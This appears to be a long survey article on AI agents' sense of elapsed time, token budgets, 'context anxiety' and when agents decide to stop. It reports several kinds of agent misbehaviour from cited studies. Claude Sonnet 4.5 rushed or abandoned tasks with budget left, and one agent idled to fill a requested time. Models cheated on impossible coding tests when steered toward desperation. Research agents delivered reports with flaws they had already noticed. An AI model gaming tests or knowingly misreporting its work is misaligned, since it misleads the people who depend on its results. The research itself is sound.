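Current agents do better but are still far from accurate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The 222 tasks ranged from exam questions to research projects. They compared each agent's forecast of how long a task would take with the time it took in a separate run with no time limit. In other runs, they gave the agent a clock and told it to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. They measured error as a factor,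 so if the true time is 10 minutes, estimates of 5 and 20 minutes are both wrong by a factor of 2.

| | Typical error of forecast | Typical error against requested time | Runs within 5% of requested time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.6× | 2.9× | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8× | 1.8× | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9× | 1.2× | 63% |

Most forecasts were too long, but they grew roughly in proportion to the actual durations, so these agents can tell long jobs from short ones. They also do not seem to be quoting human working times, since in an earlier test Fable 5 and Sol gave estimates three to four times longer for a skilled professional than for themselves.

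Astra forecasts no better than Fable, but it keeps to a requested time far more closely. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra took 12 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times longer. An agent can keep to a requested time without knowing how long the work needs, by checking a clock and working until the time is up. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish the work and then ran a command that waited out the remaining time.

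### A sense of time, or inference from text?

The best argument for calling token counting a sense of time is that a pendulum clock also tracks time by counting, using swings of equal duration. A model produces tokens at a fairly even rate, and the line-breaking research shows that a transformer can keep a running count over short spans. If it multiplied a longer count by an average time per token learned in training, it could estimate how long it had been writing, but the estimate would leave out time spent waiting for a tool.

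However, the rate depends on the hardware and on how busy the service is, and nothing in the context window shows when it changes. Agents also behave as though they had no time limit. In one of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. At its usual speed of about 80 tokens per second, it had written nearly 50,000 tokens before it first checked.

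Each agent also estimated how long 23 of its own finished runs had taken, first with the full record and then with timestamps and other signs of time removed. Without them, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4. Astra's rose from almost no error to a factor of about 2.6, and Fable's rose from roughly 1.4 to about 2.6. The accurate estimates therefore depended on the signs of time in the record.

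This doesn't prove that timestamps alone made the difference, because the edited record also left out the model's reasoning, which made up much of the text whose length could have served as a proxy for elapsed time. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions, where reasoning takes up nearly all the time. On the other tasks, their errors without time cues were only 1.7 and 1.4. In an earlier set of runs, the number of visible events in the record correlated with the true duration slightly better than the agents' own estimates did (0.91 against 0.86 in Claude Code).

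A standard transformer can't sense elapsed time, so it has to convert tokens to seconds by inference from text, including text it has written itself. Suppose the same model is served at half the speed, with identical tokens and no time cues, and is then asked how long the run took. If it sensed time, its estimate should double. A standard transformer can't make that adjustment because its input hasn't changed.

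Researchers don't yet know whether a model updates such an estimate as it works or forms one only when asked, and these experiments can't settle the question because they measured behaviour. A probe for elapsed time might settle it if researchers applied it just after tool calls that produce equally short output but usually take different amounts of time. If the model keeps a running estimate, the probe's reading should rise sharply after a full test suite and barely change after a file listing, whereas a count of tokens would rise about equally after both. Researchers could then use steering to raise the estimate partway through a task with a deadline. An agent that uses the estimate should respond by checking the clock sooner or starting to wrap up.

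## Remaining budget and context anxiety

Tokens are easier to track than seconds because a harness can count them exactly and write the number remaining into the model's context. Some models that receive this number have still stopped work with plenty of tokens left, and others have exceeded their limit with no mention of it in their output.

### Shortcuts in Devin

In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that the model raised Devin's scores on end-to-end tests by 12%. The model also behaved differently late in a run. Cognition described this change in a longer post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, which coined the term "context anxiety". Nolan (2025) reports the main observations in *‘I think you’re testing me’*.

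As Sonnet 4.5 neared the end of its context window, it began summarising its work unprompted and made quicker decisions in order to finish. Sometimes it cut corners or left a task incomplete even though it had plenty of context left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and Cognition called it "very precise about these wrong estimates". It also saved its thoughts and observations to files, and *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) gives this as another reason for the rebuild.

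To stop the shortcuts, Cognition switched on Sonnet 4.5's optional one-million-token window but capped each run at 200,000 tokens. This worked, even though the agent had no more usable tokens than before. In the invented coding run, an agent that has used 120,000 tokens would have 80,000 left under either setting, but with the larger window it would appear to have 880,000.

The apparent budget changed while the usable budget stayed the same, which suggests that the apparent budget caused the early stopping. But Nolan gives no figures for how often the model stopped early before or after the change, and the larger window may have differed from the standard one in other ways.

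### Context awareness

Sonnet 4.5 was one of the Claude models that receive an updated count of their remaining tokens after every tool call. As of October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* called this feature context awareness. Anthropic compares working without this count to competing in a cooking show without a clock, and says it trained the model to use the count to persist until the end of a task.

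That makes the underestimates puzzling. The model uses up space as it writes, so relying on an old update should make it overestimate what remains. Perhaps the model reported its own estimate instead of looking up the last update, or confused the space left with the space it expected to need.

The remaining space can also grow. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes context editing, which deletes old tool results as the window fills. In a 100-turn web search test, it cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overrun the window. An agent that assumes the space reported in its last update cannot grow may therefore stop too soon.

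In Anthropic's own agents, Sonnet 4.5 also wrapped up tasks prematurely as its context limit approached, according to *Scaling Managed Agents*. Compaction didn't fix this. Anthropic explains in a post on harness design that a compacted agent carries on with a shortened history, so context anxiety can persist. The engineers instead cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps.

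If the model had been reacting only to the number of tokens left, compaction should have helped, because it frees most of the window. The model may have inferred from the summary that it was late in a long job. Or compaction may have come too late, after the model had begun to hurry. Compacting at half the usual length could test the second explanation.

daniel-guooo's *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a summary of Anthropic's post, reports that the problem was less severe in Claude Opus 4.5, which could work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* presented Cognition as a customer that trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. This is marketing, but Cognition was the company that had first complained about the problem.

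Anthropic also now lists fewer models as receiving the count. It listed four context-aware models in October 2026, but by late November it listed only Claude Haiku 4.5 and the deprecated Sonnet 4.5, and stated that no other model receives the updates. The documentation doesn't say whether Anthropic changed the newer models or corrected the list, and it doesn't mention context anxiety as a reason.

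Developers can instead give newer models a task budget, a countdown that covers reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. Anthropic describes the budget as advisory, with the model using the countdown to set priorities and finish gracefully. Developers can carry the remainder over from one request to the next. Because somebody chose this limit for the task, it is a better reason to economise than the size of the context window.

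### Refusing to write out the answer

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, made the first systematic study of context anxiety. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes

2ⁿ − 1 moves

so three disks need 7 moves and twelve need 4,095. The method is the same at every size, but the answer roughly doubles in length with each disk.

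The researchers gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks, and asked them to write each move on its own line. Another language model then read their reasoning and looked for remarks that the answer would be too long or impractical to write out. If a model abandoned a puzzle while making such a remark, the researchers counted the failure as driven by anxiety. They attributed all other failures to lack of capability.

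| | Failures driven by anxiety | Correct, 8 disks | Correct, 10 disks | Correct, 12 disks | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 41% | 8% | 0% | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 29% | 5% | 0% | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% | 7% | 0% | 60,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 61% | 22% | 4% | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% | 16% | 2% | 64,000 |
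| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% | 3% | 0% | 65,536 |

The worry models expressed doesn't explain the differences in their accuracy. Gemini seldom expressed worry and had the lowest average accuracy of the six models, while Sonnet 3.7 expressed the most and ranked third.

Sonnet 4.5, the model that gave rise to the term "context anxiety", has the second-lowest share. However, the two settings are different enough that a model could easily have one problem without the other. In Devin, it hurried after a long stretch of work, and it got an update on its remaining tokens after each tool call. In the puzzle, it wrote a single response without tools, so it got no such updates, and the relevant limit was the maximum length of one response.

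Some of the worry was also justified. Igbinedion and colleagues write that every puzzle fits within the models' limits, but they also estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move. At that rate, a twelve-disk puzzle, which takes 4,095 moves, would need about 102,000 tokens, far above the 64,000 allowed. These puzzles, the hardest in the set, account for about a third of Sonnet 3.7's failures. The model refused nearly all of them, so they may account for almost half of the failures ascribed to its anxiety. The estimate of 25 may be too high, because Sonnet 4.5 solves 2% of twelve-disk puzzles, which would be impossible if the estimate were right. For the other models, the estimate is 13 tokens per move, or about 53,000 for twelve disks. That leaves DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi less than 7,000 tokens for reasoning, if reasoning counts toward the limit.

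Even by the higher estimate, a ten-disk answer takes only about 26,000 tokens, so giving up at that size for lack of space was a mistake.

### What the worry costs

Harder puzzles produce both more worry and more failures, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the harm. Igbinedion and colleagues therefore fitted a regression:

accuracy = α + β × anxiety + model effect + disk effect + error

The model and disk effects give each model and each puzzle size its own baseline, so the regression roughly compares attempts by the same model at the same size, with and without a worried remark. In this comparison, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower for attempts with a worried remark. In the same regression on the 1,007 correct answers, those with a worried remark took 2,323 more tokens, or 54% more.

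Neither result shows that worry harms performance. A model that gets lost in its reasoning is likely to write more, remark on the length, and fail. Longer reasoning also has more places where such a remark can occur, which could explain the 54% even if worry has no effect on efficiency.

The researchers repeated the test with a task that involved finding the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. The longest answers should take about 7,000 tokens, well under every model's limit, so worry about running out of space was never justified. Attempts with worried remarks were again much less accurate. Among correct attempts, however, those with worried remarks were shorter than those without. This is the reverse of the puzzle result, although the paper describes the effects as going in the same direction. The evidence for lower accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for lower efficiency.

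### Did overestimating the length cause the worry?

Igbinedion and colleagues propose that a model overestimates how many tokens the answer will take, concludes that it won't fit, and gives up. They measured each model's calibration as a ratio:

T = estimated tokens / actual tokens

Models overestimated by about 24% in attempts with worried remarks and underestimated by 19% in the others.

The timing of the estimate is a problem for this account. After the model had finished, the researchers showed it the solution and told it to count the tokens in the final answer, leaving out the reasoning. This measures how well a model counts tokens in a text it can see. A decision to give up would depend on a forecast of text the model hasn't written yet, and the researchers didn't ask for that forecast.

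The two errors could arise without any worry. Models probably write shorter answers when they abandon the puzzle than when they complete it. If they can't count tokens exactly and guess close to a typical length, they will overestimate short answers and underestimate long ones. The mix of models also matters, because the attempts that show worry come disproportionately from Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. Igbinedion and colleagues account for differences between models in their regressions but describe no similar adjustment for the estimates.

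A better test would ask the model to forecast its token use before it starts, then state a randomly chosen limit, such as 20,000 or 100,000 tokens for the same ten-disk puzzle. If the account is right, models should give up mainly when their forecast exceeds the stated limit, even if the forecast is wrong. Cognition's change to the context window was closer to this design because it directly changed the apparent limit.

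The detector also misses worries that the model doesn't put into words. When a model silently shortens its work, the result is recorded as a failure of capability. The detector makes many mistakes even with explicit remarks. On 50 samples that three people also labelled, it flagged 21% of those the people considered free of worry and missed 20% of those they considered worried, though the people often disagreed with each other. A gap as large as 73% versus 11% can remain despite errors of this size, but the ranking of the models near the bottom of the table may change.

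### Training on reasoning without worry

To see whether the behaviour can change, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They collected correct solutions from several models, removed any with worried remarks, and trained only on the reasoning so that the model wouldn't just memorise moves. For the main test, they trained on even numbers of disks and tested on odd ones. They also trained a control model on the unfiltered correct solutions, using the same amount of data and the same settings.

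| Correct answers | Before training | Without worried examples | All correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Grid, 5 × 5 | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Grid, 7 × 7 | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |

Training on the filtered examples cut the rate of worried remarks from 28% to 12% on puzzles with five disks and from 63% to 34% on those with seven. Accuracy barely improved. Out of 30 puzzles of each size, the trained model solved two more with five disks and one more with seven. It often reasoned at great length, up to 38,000 tokens, and still failed. So worry probably didn't cause most of these failures, even when the model expressed it.

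At five disks, the model trained without worried examples solved 25 puzzles and the control solved 14, too large a difference to be luck. Training on worried examples, even correct ones, appears to have hurt the model's performance. But worry appears more often in reasoning about large puzzles, so removing those examples probably also left a larger share of easy ones, and the control doesn't separate the two effects. On the small grids, where the trained model improved most, the control improved nearly as much, so most of that gain came from training on correct reasoning in general.

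### The "desperate" representation

The model's internal activations could show a reaction to a shrinking budget that its output never mentions. The nearest evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Sonnet 4.5 itself. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers computed each emotion's vector by averaging the residual stream over its stories, subtracting the average over all emotions, and removing some directions that vary in neutral text. They stress that these vectors don't imply that the model feels anything.

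Sofroniew and colleagues give an example from a coding session in which the model reasons, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient", and goes on to the remaining tasks. If the session had a window of one million tokens, about half of it was still free. The "desperate" vector becomes more active as the model assesses its remaining budget. The "happy" vector, which is active when the model notes that the user wants to continue, becomes less active. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model associates token limits with negative reactions.

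This single excerpt can't show how often a low budget has this effect, because the researchers chose their examples by ranking transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios by how active each vector was and reading the top fifty. The "desperate" vector may also be responding to the hurried wording, since it directly makes words such as "urgent" more likely. These vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current text and don't keep a lasting record, so "desperate" is at best a reaction to the budget and can't be the model's count of it.

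The excerpt doesn't show that the vector changed what the model did. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* states that the pattern prompted the remark about efficiency, but the researchers observed only that the two occurred together.

The vector did affect other behaviour. In one set of tests, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, and could admit defeat or cheat, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. Steering against "desperate" lowered the cheating rate to about 5%, and steering towards it raised the rate to about 70%. Steering with "calm" had the reverse effect. In some of the steered runs, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, which is a good reason to doubt a detector that looks only for worried remarks.

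The "desperate" vector may play a part both in cheating on an impossible test and in cutting corners near a token limit, since the two are similar, but this is a guess. The researchers' own methods could test it. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, they changed only the dose in a message about a painkiller and saw the "afraid" vector rise as the dose became dangerous. One could change only the number of tokens in a budget update, from 165,000 remaining to 5,000, and read the "desperate" vector right after it. Then one could suppress the vector late in a long run. If the agent still wrapped up early, desperation wouldn't be the cause.

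### Agents that ignore the meter

Other agents do not react to their budget at all. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. Each run had a budget of 50,000 tokens. The prompt included a running count of tokens used and remaining, and a warning that the agent would fail the task if it went over budget. Ramp sells software for controlling business spending, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

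In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. That alone is weak evidence that they ignored it, because a model can use information without mentioning it, but how much of the budget they used, their success rates and their number of turns didn't noticeably change either. Lowering the agent's grade for every token used made no difference. In over 5,000 turns, no agent used the tool for requesting a larger budget.

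Ramp then made the agent choose between extending its budget and ending the run when its tokens ran out. The agent extended the budget 97% of the time when the instructions presented this as the default, and 79% when they presented both options neutrally. It had little reason to end the run, since that meant failing a task it had been told to complete. The 18-point difference suggests that the agent's choice depended partly on how the instructions were worded, and not only on the state of the work.

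In the last experiment, a separate model, the controller, made the decision. It saw the task, the tokens used, and a record of the files changed, tests run and commands executed. Approving more tokens earned 1 point if the agent went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, while refusing always earned half a point. If p is the chance of success, the expected scores are

approve: p, refuse: ½

so the controller should approve whenever p is above one half. Ramp used 100 runs that had reached their limit. Half would have succeeded with more tokens, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

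| Correct decisions | Record of the work only | Told the chance of success | With good advice | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 100% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 100% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 100% | 90% | 34% |

Every controller made the right choice once it knew a particular task's chance of success, so the controllers could do the arithmetic. They had trouble judging from the record whether the agent was close to a solution, and only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing. Managing a budget therefore depends on an estimate of progress, which an exact token count doesn't provide. Ramp attributes the other four models' results to a bias towards approval, but its figures show something closer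 to guesswork. GPT-5.4, for example, approved 58% of the runs that would have succeeded and 60% of those that would have failed.

In the last two columns, the prompt included a recommendation from "a colleague", and most controllers followed it whether or not it was right. Having a separate controller make the decision removes the agent's stake in continuing, but it gives little protection if the agent or anyone else can give the controller an opinion.

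### Learning to use a budget

Ramp suggests that models ignore the meter because their training never rewarded them for saving tokens. The ChronoState experiment supports this kind of explanation, since its model gained nothing from seeing the elapsed time until it was trained to act on that information. But some models react to a countdown without special training. In BombRush, two of the four models wrote less at each step as the seconds ran down, perhaps because beating the countdown was the goal of the game.

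Research on budget-aware tool use tries to get agents to use their remaining budget when deciding what to do. Ramp cites *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), by Tengxiao Liu and colleagues, to support the view that a budget is useful only when combined with a system for tracking and planning. Such a system could set aside tokens for each part of the job. In the invented coding run, it might reserve 80,000 of the 200,000 tokens for getting the test suite to pass, and reconsider its plan if the first three subtasks used more than 120,000.

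Training a model to use its remaining token count can also go wrong. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model rushed its work in Devin. If training rewards only success, the model has no reason to save tokens. If it heavily penalizes running out, stopping early with something finished becomes the safer choice. A model trained on runs with many different limits, some generous and some too small for the task, would have to learn when saving tokens is worth the loss in quality.

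## Judging that the work is done

The controllers in Ramp's tests had exact counts of the tokens an agent had used, but most could not determine whether it was close to a solution. An agent faces the same problem with its own work whenever it chooses between making another tool call and sending a final message. If it misjudges, it may stop while the task is unfinished and resources remain, or continue after the work is done.

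In *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026), a small visual planner had to reach a goal in a game called FrozenLake and then stop. It stopped at the right moment 92.5% of the time, too early 1.3% of the time and too late 6.0% of the time. These errors are easy to count because the game has a definite end, which many agent tasks lack.

### Finished, as good as it gets, or time to hand over

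An agent may stop for any of three reasons. It may think the task is finished, which in the invented coding run is true once the full test suite passes. It may think it can't improve the result any further, which matters for open-ended jobs such as making a program as fast as possible, where no test marks the end. Or it may think it's time to hand over, for example because it needs the user's permission to delete a file.

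An agent's run can end before the task is finished. This happens, for example, when the agent rightly stops to ask for permission and nobody is there to answer. An agent can also finish the task and fail to report it, so *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents that act in a physical or simulated space, scores the final state of the world separately from the agent's report. It also recalculates the results as if every agent had reported success. On tasks with a goal to reach, this raises the scores only of agents that had reached it.

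### When agents stop

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed how long agents keep working on two benchmarks. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours, and FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a limit of 20 hours. Agents can submit work repeatedly and only the best submission counts, so extra work can't lower the score.

| | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
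|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended early | 65.6% | 77.4% |
| Median share of the time limit used by those runs | 32% | 53% |
| Last submission before stopping was a new best | 26% | 30% |
| Other submissions in the same runs were a new best | 47% | 44% |
| Later gain of similar runs that kept going (points out of 100) | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The AutoLab logs show that the agent itself ended these runs. FrontierSWE doesn't record why its runs ended early, but nearly all of those runs ended shortly after a submission.

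Models differ greatly in how long they keep working. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used a median of 21% of the time limit, while GLM-5.2 typically used all of it. Gemini and GPT-5.5 ranked sixth and seventh of seven models in points gained relative to the time allowed, but first and second relative to the time they worked, so slow progress doesn't explain why they stopped early.

The last row of the table compares each run that ended early with runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but kept working. It suggests that many agents could have raised their scores by continuing. The comparison is imperfect because the agents that continued may have had better ideas left to try, and neither benchmark made stopped agents resume to see whether they would improve.

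### Stopping follows handing in work

A sensible agent on an open-ended task might stop when its score has stalled. To test for this, Zheng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same point in the time limit, so that ability, difficulty and elapsed time could not explain the differences. They then fitted a regression of this form:

chance of stopping in the next step = baseline + a × ln(time since last improvement) + b × ln(time since last submission) + c × score

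One step is 2.5% of the time limit. If stalled progress made agents stop, a, the coefficient on time since the last improvement, should be positive. Without the submission term, a was −1.18 percentage points on AutoLab and −1.92 on FrontierSWE, so an agent was more likely to stop soon after an improvement. With the submission term, a was close to zero on both benchmarks, while b, the coefficient on time since the last submission, was −1.65 on AutoLab and −2.54 on FrontierSWE. The score also had almost no effect. Agents were more likely to stop soon after submitting work, whether or not it was better than what they already had.

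This doesn't prove that submitting work causes an agent to stop, because an agent that has already decided to stop will probably save its work first. About a fifth of AutoLab submissions had wording that suggested wrapping up, and the agent stopped within one step after 31% of those, compared with 5% of the others. Either way, runs don't usually end because of a long stall. FrontierSWE is a partial exception, because agents there were more likely to stop after a submission that repeated the previous score than after one that scored worse than their best.

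In their final messages on AutoLab, agents claimed that the work was complete in 86.7% of the runs they ended, and claimed an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns in 26.4%. Only 3.4% of these messages mentioned time, which gives little support to the idea that agents stop for fear of running out of time, as in context anxiety, though a model need not state its reason. Another run by the same model later overtook 24% of the runs that claimed a limit, compared with 46% of those with other claims of completion, so claims of a limit carried some information.

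About 11% of the endings happened without the agent deciding to stop. It announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text so that nothing ran, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Other runs surpassed these 66% of the time.

### Finished after 65 seconds

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight combinations of model and harness 100 research tasks each, with instructions to go from a hypothesis to a finished report without human help. The runs averaged 92 steps, but one run by Qwen3.7-Max ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent had written a hypothesis and a way to disprove it, but no experiment code. It said it was stopping and added, "Ready for your next instruction."

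In another run, the same model started a forecasting job in the background, said it would check the results, and asked the user what to focus on next. This ended its turn, and the harness killed the job. The agent correctly treated the work as unfinished, but it mistakenly treated an unattended run as a conversation, in which pausing for a reply would have been reasonable.

Fei and colleagues note that every run had a time and token budget, and that they can't rule out budget pressure as a cause of early endings in general. Such pressure is unlikely to explain a run that lasted 65 seconds.

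Agents also hand in work they know is flawed. An AI judge, which agreed fairly well with human experts overall, found that in 82.5% of runs the agent identified a serious problem during its review and then delivered the report without fixing it. One agent reported that a simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%. In its review, the agent noted that the network was almost certainly broken, which made the main finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network required changing only one line, but the agent instead left the claim in the abstract. Being better at judging the work wouldn't have helped here, because the agent had already recognized the problem.

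### How much is left to gain

Whether an open-ended task is worth continuing depends on the chance of another improvement and on its likely size. Zheng and colleagues write the expected value of one more step as

D = π × μ(g) − c

where π is the chance of a new best score, μ(g) is its expected size and c is the cost of the step. The headroom, g, is the distance between the run's best score and the level other runs reach on the task.

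Stalling and headroom affect different parts of this formula. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of a new best by 0.92 on AutoLab and 0.74 on FrontierSWE, but had no detectable effect on the size of the improvement. A run 10 points behind others by the same model made jumps 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. For example, two GLM runs on the same task had both stalled for about 10% of the time limit. The run at 65 points went on to gain 22.7, while the run at 91 points gained 1.0.

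Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long stall has lowered π, the chance that another step brings an improvement, to 8%, but the run is far behind and the expected gain from an improvement is 20 points. Another step is worth 1.6 points on average, before subtracting the resources it uses. A second run that has just improved might have a π of 10% but an expected gain of only 5 points, which makes another step worth 0.5 points. An agent that judged by recent progress would stop the first run, even though another step is worth more there.

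The agent usually doesn't know its headroom because it doesn't know what other runs have scored. Zheng and colleagues estimated it from other models' results on the same task, then simulated stopping rules on the recorded runs. When each rule used half the time limit on average, one based on this estimate scored 5.9 points above the best standard strategies on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. A version based on stalling instead gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points.

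A harness without such results can start a fresh run whenever the agent quits and keep the best submission. In simulation, this added 4.4 and 3.5 points within the original time limit, mostly by using time that the agent would have left unused. A harness can also refuse to let the agent stop. On EdgeBench, a benchmark whose harness does this, each model made 31% to 43% of its average score gain between hour 2 and hour 12 after hour 6.

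### Overthinking and the end-of-thinking marker

Long reasoning chains often show the opposite error, which researchers call overthinking. The model reaches a correct answer, keeps re-checking it, and sometimes switches to a wrong one. Researchers can measure this by cutting a chain off at various points and making the model answer immediately.

*SyncThink* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared these forced answers with the rank of the marker that ends the thinking phase. A rank of 1 means the marker is the most likely next token. Early in a chain, the marker falls below rank 10,000. It rises to about 1,000 as the model finds an approach, fluctuates between 100 and 1,000 while the model works and checks, and then climbs to 1.

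On a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, the accuracy of forced answers levelled off about 60% of the way through the chain, when the marker's median rank was still about 1,000. So the rank indicates how ready the model is to stop, which comes later than its ability to answer.

To close the gap, Li and colleagues end the thinking phase as soon as

rank ≤ t × exp(−0.8 H)

where t is the number of tokens written and H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy. After 500 tokens, the marker needs a rank of 500 or better if H is 0, but about 100 or better if H is 2. Averaged over three models and four sets of questions, accuracy was 62.0% with 656 tokens, compared with 61.2% and 2,141 tokens for complete chains.

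The rule is partly a gradual length limit. After several hundred tokens, the marker's usual rank during the checking phase can be good enough to trigger a stop whenever the model is confident of its next word. But length can't be the whole explanation, because cutting every reasoning chain at a fixed fraction of its length did little or no better than not reasoning at all.

### When the reasoning is complete

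The first correct answer isn't necessarily the best place to stop. In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) also recorded how much the model wrote after they cut off its thinking. When they cut very early, the answer was short and often wrong. When they cut somewhat later, accuracy rose, but the model made up for the missing reasoning with a longer answer, which cancelled some of the saving. When they cut later still, both accuracy and answer length levelled off. They call the start of this last stage the reasoning completion point. It usually comes when the model first states a definite answer, but its place in the chain varies widely between problems and models, so an average such as 60% is a poor guide to any one chain.

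Their detector tracks the marker's rank from sentence to sentence. It ends the reasoning if the marker is in the top 5, has stayed in the top 20 for three steps or the top 50 for six, or has climbed from the top 1,000 through the top 100 and top 50 to the top 10 over four steps. *The Evolution of Thought* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this work, reports that the detector saved up to 44% of tokens while preserving accuracy.

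The residual stream offers an earlier signal than the marker. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a linear probe to predict the logarithm of the remaining reasoning length at each paragraph break, with an R² of about 0.8. In the same paper, models rated after every step how far they were from solving the problem, and the ratings generally improved along the chain. When the probe predicts that little reasoning remains, DyCon lowers the scores of words that start another round of checking. The progress vector may produce this kind of word bias by accident, but DyCon applies it deliberately and varies its strength with the model's state.

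That dependence seems to matter. On a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 50.0% by itself and 53.3% with DyCon, using 16% fewer tokens. Suppressing the same words by a constant amount lowered accuracy to 33.3%, but it also shortened the reasoning much more, so some of the loss may come from how strong the suppression was. A probe trained on remaining length also learns to predict when the model will stop, which may not be when it should, since the remaining length includes any pointless re-checking.

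### Settled but not necessarily right

An agent can also settle on an answer too soon and spend the rest of the run following it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for an internal sign of this. They gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions that it could research with a search tool, and ran each question ten times. For each question, they compared the residual streams of different runs at the same step:

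similarity = average over pairs of runs of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

If the runs have settled on the same approach, the similarity should be high and they should behave alike afterward. Higher similarity at step 4 did go with less variation in the number of steps the runs took (a correlation of −0.35).

Much of this is probably because the runs read the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for the full text, adding the residual stream did not detectably improve the prediction. The correlation disappeared on hard questions.

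The measure also didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the model nearly always got right and 0.93 for those it kept giving the same wrong answer to. Linear probes for correctness in single runs did no better than guessing. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs more alike than adding neutral text of the same length did, but didn't make them more accurate. Mehta and Datta therefore treat the measure as a sign that an agent has settled, and say it can't show whether the agent settled prematurely. The measure also requires several runs of the same task, so an agent can't use it to judge a single run.

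### Facts outside the model

Signals from reasoning chains apply only partly to agent runs. A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, so once the model has worked out the answer, the answer is in its context. A coding agent's work is finished only if the tests pass, and reasoning alone can't make them pass. The end-of-thinking marker also has a narrower meaning in an agent, because a reasoning model may think before every tool call. When the marker ranks high among possible next tokens, that indicates only that the model is ready to act. A closer equivalent would be the probability that the model starts a final message instead of a tool call. One could track whether that probability rises when hidden tests begin to pass or only when the agent has submitted something.

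Models do represent some evidence about the outside world. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tests models that decide an agent's next move, including cases where the record claims success for a step that had no effect. Linear probes on the residual stream detected whether the last step had really worked with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.79 on apps, tasks or goals not used to fit them. The AUC for the models' own scores for whether to proceed was 0.16 to 0.24 lower. Where failure was only implicit in a long description of the screen, a text-only classifier reached 0.59, so the probes did more than pick up obvious words. The models apparently had useful evidence of failure and didn't fully use it, much like the research agents that ignored their own reviews.

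But, as with clock time, a probe can only find evidence that has reached the context. If a test command skips half the tests but prints the same success message as a complete run, the probe can't detect that tests were skipped.

### Requiring evidence before a stop

A harness can reject an agent's claim that it has finished unless the agent supports the claim with evidence. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this evidence-carrying termination. Before the run, someone writes a contract that lists every answer the task requires and the operations allowed for deriving it. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that links each answer to specific tool results.

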